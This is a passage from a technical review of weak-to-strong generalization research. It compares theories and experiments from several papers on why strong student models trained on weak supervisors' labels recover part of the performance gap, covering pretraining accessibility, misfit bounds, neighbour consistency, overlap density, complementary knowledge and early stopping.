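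Only one experiment, on reward modelling, tried to change salience directly. Before training the student on weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. They drew on an earlier finding that a model trained to predict online reviews develops a clear internal representation of sentiment. The extra step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percent, even when the strong ceiling model had also gone through it.

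This increase must be in percentage points, because the original PGR was about 0.1 and a relative increase of 20 percent would have taken it only to 0.12. When they also stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only from the correct labels, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4.

If the step made preferences more salient, it is the best evidence in the experiments that salience causes larger gains, because the researchers changed salience without changing the model's size. But they did not use a probe to check whether preferences had become easier to read. Some of the replies also came from humans or stronger models, so the text itself may have taught the student what a good reply looks like.

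### A threshold for the pretrained direction

A theory of why pretraining should matter comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They model the student's activations as random vectors x with d entries and the covariance matrix

Σ = I + λvvᵀ

This means that the activations vary equally in all directions, apart from additional variance λ along the direction v. The direction v stands for the main concept that the model picked up in pretraining. The correct label is f(v\*·x), where v\* is the direction of the concept that the student should learn and f is a curved function. The supervisor uses a somewhat wrong direction, so its labels are f(v_weak·x). All directions have length 1, which makes the product of two of them the cosine of the angle between them, or their overlap. The quality of pretraining for this task is the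 overlap

ρ = |v·v\*|

The student is a direction w that training adjusts one example at a time. To model pretraining, Yao and colleagues start w at the direction along which a sample of activations varies most, which is an estimate of v. A student without pretraining starts at a random direction, whose overlap with v\* is typically about 1/√d. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that, in high dimensions, this student makes no progress even with correct labels if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

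Their main result is that a threshold τ exists. Once the overlap w·v\* is at least τ, the average gradient g of the loss on weak labels satisfies

g·(w − v\*) ≥ μr² − φr

Here r is the distance between w and v\*, μ measures how strongly the loss curves around the target, and φ is an upper limit on how much the supervisor's errors distort the gradient. When r is greater than φ/μ, the right side is positive and training moves the student towards the target. With μ = 1 and φ = 0.3, for example, this movement is guaranteed until the student is 0.3 from v\*, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.955. Closer than that, the supervisor's errors can move the student away from the target.

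Pretraining has to get the student past the threshold. The condition is

ρ ≥ (τ + ε) · √((αλ² + 1) / (αλ² − 1))

where α is the number of examples per dimension and ε is a small margin. If τ is 0.7, λ is 2 and α is 5, the square root is about 1.05, so ρ must be at least about 0.74. The factor is above 1 because the student only has an estimate of v. It also requires a sufficiently large λ, since pretraining can't find a direction that hardly stands out from the noise.

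The proof covers a much smaller region than the one in which training works in simulations. Across three choices of f, the largest starting angle from the target at which it guarantees success ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, so the overlap must be at least 0.994. In the simulations, training worked from up to about 50 degrees away, an overlap of about 0.64. The guarantee therefore applies only to students that had almost the right direction before they saw any weak labels.

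A similar caution applies to one of the simulations. The supervisor's overlap with the target was 0.5, which is a distance of 1. Students that started with an overlap of 0.7 or 0.9 beat it, and students that started at 0.1 did not. But an overlap of 0.7 is a distance of 0.77, so the students that beat the supervisor were closer to the target from the start. A test in which ρ was 0.4 is more informative, because the student started further from the target than its supervisor and, with a suitable learning rate, still ended up closer.

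After long training, students drifted back towards the supervisor. This must happen in this model because a student that adopts v_weak fits the weak labels perfectly. The student stays better than the supervisor only if training stops before it learns to copy the supervisor. Similarly, Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse within the first pass through the training data.

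The theory is less about linear accessibility than it seems. Yao and colleagues assume that the concept is hard, meaning that the average slope of f is zero. A linear regression of the labels on the activations then finds no relation in any direction, even if ρ is 1. In this model, pretraining supplies a direction with high variance, which is closer to what Marks and Tegmark mean by salience. The theorem supports the claim that a student needs a good pretrained direction, but not the claim that a linear probe would measure how good that direction is.

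### Eliciting a feature that the student only partly has

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) starts from a weaker assumption. The student has a small subspace V that contains the target direction, but it doesn't have that direction or one close to it. The reward, a score for how good a reply is, is a sum of parts. Each part belongs to one task and depends on one direction θ in that task's subspace. The supervisor is a small network specialised in a single task.

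The narrower search makes the difference. In their simulation, activations have 1,024 entries and each subspace has 128 dimensions. A random direction in the whole space has a typical overlap of 0.03 with θ, while one in the subspace has 0.09. Training then works as follows:

1. The student draws inputs from its own distribution, which lies almost entirely in V.
2. The supervisor scores them.
3. A fixed nonlinear function transforms the scores, which makes the signal about θ easier to detect.
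4. The student turns its neurons towards whatever direction explains the transformed scores.

Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant share of the student's neurons for the task end up close to θ. The number of steps needed grows like s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the size of the whole space. For s = 128, this is about 1,450 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the simulation, the neurons that met the starting conditions reached an overlap of about 0.95 with θ.

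A plausible explanation for the increase from 72 to 78 percent is that the pretrained model's features are in the right region but don't point in the right direction. Training on weak labels would then turn them towards that direction, making the concept easier for a linear probe to read. Awano and Suzuki similarly think that the extra training on reward-modelling text concentrates the student's inputs in the task's subspace.

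They also prove that the student keeps the features it has for other tasks, if those tasks have more neurons or a smaller weight in the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning lost these features in the simulation, where neurons for a second, related task drifted to an overlap of about 0.8 with the target's direction. Training on weak labels took 10,000 steps, while fine-tuning had not finished after 20 million. But fine-tuning drew its inputs from all 1,024 dimensions and left the labels untransformed. The comparison therefore shows the value of the student's choice of inputs and of the transformation, not that weak labels are better than correct ones.

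The theorem does not explain a positive PGR. In it, the student's error about θ cannot fall below the supervisor's, so the student can at best match the supervisor on the supervisor's task. Awano and Suzuki count the student as better because it keeps abilities for other tasks that the supervisor never had. Burns and colleagues instead measured the student's accuracy on the task that the supervisor labelled. The theorem also covers only the directions of the neurons, not the output layer that combines them into a score.

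*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains how a student can beat its supervisor on the same task. In its theoretical setup, the correct answer depends on two directions, one easy and one hard. The supervisor, which has little pretraining, learns only the easy one. The student already has the hard direction from pretraining, because it is useful across many tasks, and learns the easy one from the weak labels. It ends up with both unless it trains for so long that it forgets the hard one. This is close to a formal version of the accessibility explanation, but the paper assumes the student's advantage.

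Better representations can also work against the student. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes each model by the patterns of answers that its main representations can produce. Let P_w and P_s be the operations that keep only the part of a set of labels ŷ that the weak and the strong model can produce. The supervisor's labels lack the part (I − P_w)ŷ. The strong model could have learned

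P_s(I − P_w)ŷ

from correct labels, but when it trains on weak labels it learns the corresponding errors, and this widens the gap between its predictions and those of the strong ceiling. Suppose the supervisor misses sarcasm and labels sarcastic reviews as positive. A student that represents sarcasm clearly can learn the rule that sarcastic reviews are positive, while a student that can't detect sarcasm has no way to learn it.

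On this account, a student does best when the concept is easy to read but the supervisor's mistakes are not, so a researcher would have to measure the accessibility of both.

These theories explain why pretraining helps, but none of them contains a variable for the size of the student. They need a further assumption to explain why larger students do better, for example that larger models have more accurate directions or smaller subspaces for each task.

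### Students from 471 checkpoints

The most direct data on accessibility and weak training come from the same study as the threshold theory. Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students. They used two datasets of human or AI preferences between replies: HH-RLHF, which is about helpfulness, and CAI-Harmless, which is about avoiding harm. For each dataset, they did the following:

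1. They set aside 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for weak labels and 4,000 for testing.
2. A model with about 1 billion parameters from the same family supplied the weak labels.
3. Each checkpoint trained on those labels once through, and they averaged its test accuracy over five runs.
4. They trained a linear probe with correct labels on the last token's activation at each layer, and compared the final layer's score with the student's accuracy.

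In both families, students from the earliest checkpoints did badly, and accuracy rose with later checkpoints until it levelled off and fluctuated. Pythia students failed to beat their supervisor for roughly the first 15 checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved 11 of the 154 checkpoints in the first 512 training steps and the others every 1,000 steps, so these 15 cover only about 3 percent of pretraining.

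The probe scores had a similar shape. Yao and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit to the probe score explains. They did the same with the model's evaluation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The table also gives rank correlations, which are negative for the loss because a lower loss is better:

| Students and dataset | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
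|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, CAI-Harmless | 0.898 | 0.261 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| Pythia-6.9B, HH-RLHF | 0.662 | 0.370 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| OLMo-7B, CAI-Harmless | 0.560 | 0.349 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| OLMo-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.440 | 0.448 | 0.66 | −0.49 |

They conclude that linear readability predicts the success of weak training better than evaluation loss does. Measured by R², this is clearly true for Pythia. For OLMo on HH-RLHF, evaluation loss predicts success as well as the probe does, and for OLMo on CAI-Harmless it ranks the checkpoints slightly better.

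The R² values probably also exaggerate the probe's advantage. Loss falls steeply at the start of pretraining and slowly afterwards, so a straight-line fit on loss is poor even if loss ranks the checkpoints well. For Pythia on CAI-Harmless, the probe's lead is 0.64 in R² but 0.13 in rank correlation, which could be noise with 50 checkpoints.

These figures use only the first 50 checkpoints, which for Pythia end about 27 percent of the way through pretraining. Almost everything about a model improves in that period, and any two quantities that start near chance and rise will correlate. The study's very small p-values are calculated as if the checkpoints were independent, although neighbouring ones share nearly all their training. For OLMo on CAI-Harmless, the R² is 0.56 but the rank correlation is only 0.39, which suggests that much of the fit comes from a few very poor early checkpoints.

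The later checkpoints matter more for explaining why larger students do better, because finished models are on the plateau. If small differences in accessibility explained differences in gains, the correlation should continue on the plateau, at least weakly, but Yao and colleagues report no correlation there.

They also correlate the probe score with the student's accuracy rather than with PGR. Suppose that PGR is 0.5 at every checkpoint and the supervisor scores 60 percent. As pretraining raises the ceiling from 62 to 74 percent, the student's accuracy rises from 61 to 67 percent. The score of a probe trained on correct labels would rise with the ceiling and therefore correlate with the student's accuracy, even though accessibility had no effect on the share of the gap that the student recovered. PGR would be a poor measure for the earliest checkpoints, because it is meaningless when the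 ceiling is below the supervisor's accuracy, but it could be used for later ones.

It is also unclear how the students were trained. The main text describes a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, while the appendix describes fine-tuning the models, with weak training as a nonlinear search through their parameters. If the model was frozen, the student was itself a final-layer probe that differed from the other probe mainly in its labels. Both would improve whenever the final activations did, so part of the correlation would be built in. If the whole model was trained on the weak labels, the correlation would be real evidence that the pretrained activations affect what fine-tuning achieves.

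The timing of the probes raises a similar problem. The text refers to probes on the pretrained checkpoints, but the captions of the probe curves attribute the scores to "each weak-to-strong model". If the researchers probed the models after the weak training, the scores would partly result from that training, as in the increase from 72 to 78 percent, and so couldn't explain its success.

The checkpoints show that weak training fails on a model with almost no pretraining and succeeds on one with more. This is an important part of the accessibility explanation, although other theoretical work finds gains without any pretrained features. The checkpoint result concerns reward modelling, where Burns and colleagues found the smallest and flattest PGR, so it tests the explanation on the kind of task that most needs explaining.

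The study uses only one student from each model family, so it does not vary student size. Extending its result to larger students means assuming that adding parameters affects a concept's accessibility in the same way as more pretraining. This is doubtful for the in-context task in Pythia, where accessibility levelled off at about 1 billion parameters. If accessibility drives the gains, Pythia students above that size should all recover about the same share of the performance gap (PGR) on that task, and any rise in PGR would need another explanation.

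## Other explanations for the gains of larger students

Accessibility alone does not explain why performance gap recovered (PGR) fell with student size on chess, or why a chain of intermediate supervisors raised PGR. Researchers have proposed other sources for the gains, including supervisor errors that the student fails to copy, the mix of training examples, knowledge that only the supervisor has, and early stopping. Several of these still require a student that can represent the concept, so they mostly supplement the accessibility explanation.

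### Errors that the student cannot copy

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a lower bound on how much a student improves on its supervisor. Their theorem covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as an essay's grade. The student has a fixed representation, and training only fits a simple function on top of it, as a linear probe does. Let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between the outputs of f and g. If the student learns the available function that best fits the weak labels, then

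d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

The last term is the *misfit*, which measures how much the student still disagrees with the labels it trained on. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the functions available to the student must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available, as is true of linear functions. Second, one of these functions must give the correct answers.

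Suppose the true score of a review is 2s, where s is its sentiment, and the supervisor predicts 1.5s + l, where l is the review's length. Sentiment and length are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. A student that represents sentiment but not length can only learn a multiple of s, and 1.5s fits the weak labels best. Its misfit to those labels is 1, and its error is 0.25, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

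A student that represents both sentiment and length can learn 1.5s + l and so copy the supervisor perfectly. Its misfit is then 0, and it gains nothing. A probe trained on correct labels would score perfectly on either student, so the two don't differ in accessibility.

The proof treats functions as points in space. Training on weak labels moves the student to the point it can reach that is closest to the supervisor. If the true function is also reachable, the true function, the student and the supervisor form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from the Pythagorean theorem.

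The theorem does not imply that misfit grows with the size of the student. A larger model usually represents more things, and these may include the quirks behind the supervisor's mistakes. On this account, larger students should gain more only if their representation of the truth improves faster with size than their representation of the errors.

The account also depends on how accessible the concept is to the student. In a second theorem, the student's best available function can have an error of ε, which is the error of a probe trained on correct labels. This adds a term to the bound that grows with √ε. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.25, the misfit is 0.10 and ε is 0.01. Even with unlimited data, the extra terms in the proof can reach about 0.22, more than twice the misfit, so the theorem no longer guarantees a gain.

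In experiments, the gain was usually much closer to the misfit than this worst case. Charikar and colleagues predicted molecular properties such as solubility, using a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules as the student and two-layer versions with little pretraining as supervisors. On one of three datasets, the student's error exceeded the supervisor's error minus the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17, so the simple inequality held only roughly. Researchers can compute misfit without correct labels, but they need some to estimate the supervisor's error. Choosing the supervisor with the lowest error minus misfit gave the best student on two of the three datasets.

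They also swapped the two roles in simulations, so that the model with the better representation supplied the labels. The misfit then matched the student's *loss* of accuracy. Misfit alone can't show whether a student has improved or got worse, because that depends on whose representation is better. The larger network doesn't always have the better one. When both networks had little data for pretraining, the 8-layer network learned a worse representation than the 2-layer one, and it got worse when trained on the smaller network's labels.

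*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with the usual cross-entropy loss. It also weakened the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of k models. This adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

For language models, the best evidence that misfit matters is an experiment by Burns and colleagues, which Charikar and colleagues cite. Adding a term to the training loss made students agree less with their supervisors and become more accurate. The students' pretrained activations were the same with or without this term, so the improvement must have come from how they used the weak labels.

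### A measure that needs no correct labels

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies the same geometry through the errors that a student *can* copy. Its formula for the student's shortfall from the ceiling is P_s(I − P_w)ŷ, where ŷ is the correct labels. The size of P_s(I − P_w) depends only on the two models' representations of the texts, and it limits how large the shortfall can be for any labels.

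For example, suppose that each model can produce only one pattern of answers, apart from scaling, and that the angle between the two patterns is 30 degrees. The size of P_s(I − P_w) is then sin 30° = 0.5, so the shortfall is at most half the length of the label vector. If the two patterns are identical, the size is 0 and the student reaches its ceiling, but that ceiling is no better than what the supervisor could have learned from the same labels. A small value therefore means that the student comes close to its ceiling, but it does not imply a large gain over the supervisor.

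This kind of measure can help compare pairs of models on one set of texts. It can't replace a probe for comparing concepts, because it has the same value for any two tasks on the same texts. Sentiment and sarcasm in the same film reviews would get the same value, even if one were easy to read from the student and the other could hardly be read at all.

### Correction through similar examples

A student may also correct its supervisor because it treats similar texts alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) calls two examples neighbours if, for instance, one paraphrases the other. If a mislabelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours, a student that gives neighbours the same label can't copy the mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong. It must then ignore the mistake to match most of the weak labels.

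Their theorem measures how closely the two groups are connected with a number c. Any large enough share of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours that make up at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same label, and under some limits on the error rates, the bound is

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate and D is the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the weak labels. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement if D is below 1.5cα.

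Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their supervisor was a simple rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it was the other way round, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear probe on the vectors of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents a text as one vector. The table gives the results for the reviews that the rule labelled, using the worst of five training runs for the student. The threshold is 1.5cα, calculated from their figures:

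| Reviews | Supervisor's error (α) | c | Disagreement (D) | Threshold for a guaranteed gain | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The student improved on its supervisor for negative reviews, where the disagreement was below the threshold, and did slightly worse for positive reviews, where the disagreement was above it. On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the student's error was at most 0.16 for negative and 0.29 for positive reviews. These results fit the theory, but they come from one dataset and one student. The values of c are also estimates, because Lang and colleagues could only search for the least connected examples by trial and error.

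The explanation depends on the student's representation. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that sees only word counts could give a large positive weight to "incredible", a large negative weight to "horrible", and zero weight to every other word. It would then copy the rule exactly and learn nothing about other reviews. The theory's requirement therefore differs from accessibility, since a word-count student might well be able to learn sentiment from correct labels, but nothing in training on the rule's labels would lead it to do so.

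On this account, larger students would gain more if they were more consistent across paraphrases, but Lang and colleagues did not test whether they are. The account might also explain why PGR was often low on chess puzzles. Moving one pawn can change the best move, so correct labels on a position's neighbours may be little help in finding its best move.

### Easy and hard patterns in the same example

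*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) attributes the gains to training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. The supervisor labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern. From these labels, the student learns how the hard pattern relates to the label, and it can then handle examples that have only the hard pattern.

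Suppose that 600 of 1,000 reviews have only blunt wording (the easy pattern), 200 have only understatement (the hard pattern) and 200 have both. The supervisor is right on 95 percent of the reviews with blunt wording and guesses on the rest, so it gets 760 + 100 = 860 right. If the student matches the supervisor on the reviews with blunt wording and learns from the 200 mixed reviews to recognise understatement 90 percent of the time, it gets 760 + 180 = 940 right. If no review had both patterns, the labels for understatement would be random and the student could not learn to recognise it from them.

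Shin and colleagues call the share of examples with both patterns the *overlap density*. Their main experiment used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion, on 19 datasets. Because real texts don't come with labels for their patterns, they had to estimate which examples overlap:

1. Examples on which the supervisor has low confidence count as having only the hard pattern.
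2. Among the others, examples whose vectors are similar to those of a hard example count as having both patterns.
3. The researchers then build training sets in which the share of overlapping examples ranges from 0 to 100 percent.

Student accuracy generally rose with the share of overlapping examples. The student did worse than its supervisor on some datasets, about as well or slightly better on others, and came close to its ceiling on others. In a follow-up experiment, a method that learned to pick the data source with more overlap beat random selection on some datasets.

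Part of this rise may come from cleaner labels. The supervisor was confident on all the overlapping examples but not on all the others. Raising the overlap share therefore also removes many of the least reliable labels, which would help a student even if hard patterns had no effect. Comparing training sets with equal label accuracy would separate the two effects.

This account depends on accessibility more directly than the previous two. The students in the language experiments were linear probes, so the hard pattern had to be readable from Llama's activations before training began. Overlap density explains how the weak labels lead a probe to the right direction. It could also help explain why the same student gains more on some tasks than others, since datasets differ in how often the two patterns occur together. A larger student could gain more from the same data if hard patterns are readable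 from its activations but not from a smaller student's, but this would also be an effect of accessibility.

### Knowledge that only the supervisor has

The supervisor has trained on correct labels for the task and may know things that the student does not. The explanations so far leave this out, because they assume that the student is better than its supervisor in every respect that matters. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that such *complementary knowledge* explains part of the gain.

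They measure how similar two models are by how often they agree beyond what their accuracies would lead one to expect:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a set of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 84 percent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and they make the same mistake on 12 percent of the questions instead of the expected 4 percent. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

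They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. Before training the students on weak labels, they measured how similar each student was to its supervisor. Students that were more similar to their supervisors gained less from the training, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation fell to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Similarity then explains about 12 percent of the remaining variance, so much of the original correlation reflected that difference.

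The average accuracies over all 180 combinations were:

| Model | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Student before training on weak labels | 75.1 |
| Supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5 |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3 |
| Right whenever the ceiling model or the supervisor is right | 89.2 |

These averages correspond to a PGR of 0.46. The student closed only a third of the gap when measured against the last row, which counts everything that either model gets right.

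To separate the two sources of gain, Goel and colleagues looked at test examples that either the supervisor or the ceiling model got right, but not both. The student was right on 71.9 percent of the examples that only the ceiling model got right, which they attribute to eliciting what the student already knew. It was right on 42.2 percent of the examples that only the supervisor got right, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

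The second figure probably overstates how much the supervisor passed on. Any student that disagrees with a wrong ceiling model is right if the question has only two possible answers. Even a second ceiling model, trained on different correct labels, would correctly answer some of the questions the first got wrong, because two training runs never give identical models. Its score on those questions would be the right baseline for the 42.2 percent.

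Complementary knowledge adds to the accessibility explanation, since the student's advantage on the supervisor's mistakes still comes from its own pretraining. It also changes what to expect from larger students, because a student that already has all of its supervisor's knowledge can gain only through elicitation.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two public benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each one was to models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, so they warn that training models on each other's labels may yield smaller gains as models improve. However, this trend is among models of similar accuracy, and it may differ between a small supervisor and a much larger student. The correlation between similarity and smaller gains also does not show that similarity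 causes them. Goel and colleagues note that showing this would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

### Gains without pretraining

Medvedev and colleagues (2025) proved that a student can beat its supervisor without any pretraining. They studied random-feature networks, where only the output layer is trained and the hidden weights stay random, and their student was wider than its supervisor. These gains can't come from a concept that pretraining made accessible. Yao and colleagues cite this work in support of stopping the training early.

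A simple case shows how stopping early can help. When a linear model starts from zero and trains in small steps, it learns the part of the labels that lies along a given direction at a rate set by the variance λ of the activations along that direction. After time t it has learned this share:

1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose that the concept lies along a direction with variance 1 and the supervisor's errors lie along directions with variance 0.1. At t = 3, the student has learned 95 percent of the concept and 26 percent of the errors. At t = 50, it has learned more than 99 percent of both, so it reproduces its supervisor's labels almost exactly.

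The random-feature result shows that pretraining isn't necessary, but accessibility could still matter. The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues suggests that a wider random network can have higher linear accessibility than a narrow one, and the student's advantage may come from this difference.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied a student that has to learn its own features. Each artificial example has three patches, two with signals and one with noise. They compare an example to a photo of a dog, where the face is an easy signal, the tail is a hard one and the grass is noise. The hard signals appear with either a plus or a minus sign, so they cancel out for a linear supervisor, which can only guess on examples that have no easy signal. The student is a small two-layer network that can represent both kinds of signal but starts from random weights.

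With plenty of data, the student's test error falls almost to zero early in training, while the student still disagrees with a substantial share of the weak labels. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, training the student until it fitted all the weak labels brought its error back up to about the supervisor's level. With less data, the student fits every label, partly by memorising noise. Whether it then generalises well or fails depends on how many examples it has, and Oh and colleagues work out where the boundary lies.

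Oh and colleagues' theorems also require enough examples with both kinds of signal, much as Shin and colleagues propose. Such overlap can therefore produce gains even when the student has to learn the hard pattern from scratch. This does not contradict Yao and colleagues' theorem, in which a student without pretraining makes no progress, because the two assume different data. In Oh and colleagues' data, a few fixed signals recur across many examples, while in the threshold theory the labels have no simple trend in any direction.

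It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Yao and colleagues accept that gains are possible without pretraining under particular assumptions, but argue that pretraining is what matters in practice, as results from their earliest checkpoints suggest.

### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions when only one factor changes, and the table compares them for four such changes. Italics mark test results, and cells without italics contain only predictions. The table omits the label-free measure because that measure predicts how far a student falls short of its ceiling, not how much it gains.

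| Account | Student gets larger, accessibility stays the same | Accessibility rises, student size stays the same | Student's and supervisor's errors become more alike | Concept absent from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Same PGR | Higher PGR (*mixed: accuracy rises, PGR not reported*) | Same PGR (*evidence against, from a correlation*) | Little or no gain (*supported by early checkpoints*) |
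| Misfit | Larger gain only if the student copies fewer errors | Stronger guarantee (*supported in small regression models*) | Smaller gain (*indirect support from the extra loss term*) | No guarantee |
| Similar examples | Larger gain only if the student is more consistent | Larger gain only if consistency also rises | Smaller gain | Gain possible if the student treats similar examples alike |
| Easy and hard patterns | Same gain unless the student can use more hard patterns | Larger gain if the hard pattern gets easier to read | Smaller gain | Gain possible (*proved for a two-layer network*) |
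| Complementary knowledge | Larger gain only if the models' knowledge differs more | Larger gain if the student learns what the supervisor lacks | Smaller gain (*supported by a correlation*) | Little to elicit, but the supervisor can still pass on knowledge |
| Early stopping | Larger gain if the student learns errors more slowly | Larger gain if the concept's variance also rises | Smaller gain | Gain possible (*proved for random features*) |

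Testing whether accessibility explains the gains of larger students would require comparing students of different sizes that have equal probe scores on a task, such as an earlier checkpoint of a large model and a smaller finished model. If performance gap recovered (PGR) still differed between them, accessibility as measured by probes could not be the whole explanation.

The last column is uncertain because an early checkpoint lacks almost everything, including basic vocabulary. Its failure therefore does not show what happens when a capable model lacks one concept. A better test would be to remove texts about a single topic from the pretraining data and then train on weak labels for that topic.

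Most of the explanations have the same entry in the third column, so it mainly helps distinguish accessibility from the others. Goel and colleagues' correlation between similarity and gains is only weak evidence against accessibility. A student with good access to a concept will tend to disagree with its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, so low similarity may partly be a sign of high accessibility. Measuring similarity and accessibility in the same models would show whether similarity predicts gains among students with equal probe scores.

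None of these studies, including those by Burns and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues, reports both probe accuracy and PGR for each task across students of clearly different sizes. Shin and colleagues used a single pair of models in their language experiments. Goel and colleagues used three students of similar size and compared the models' answers, not their activations.
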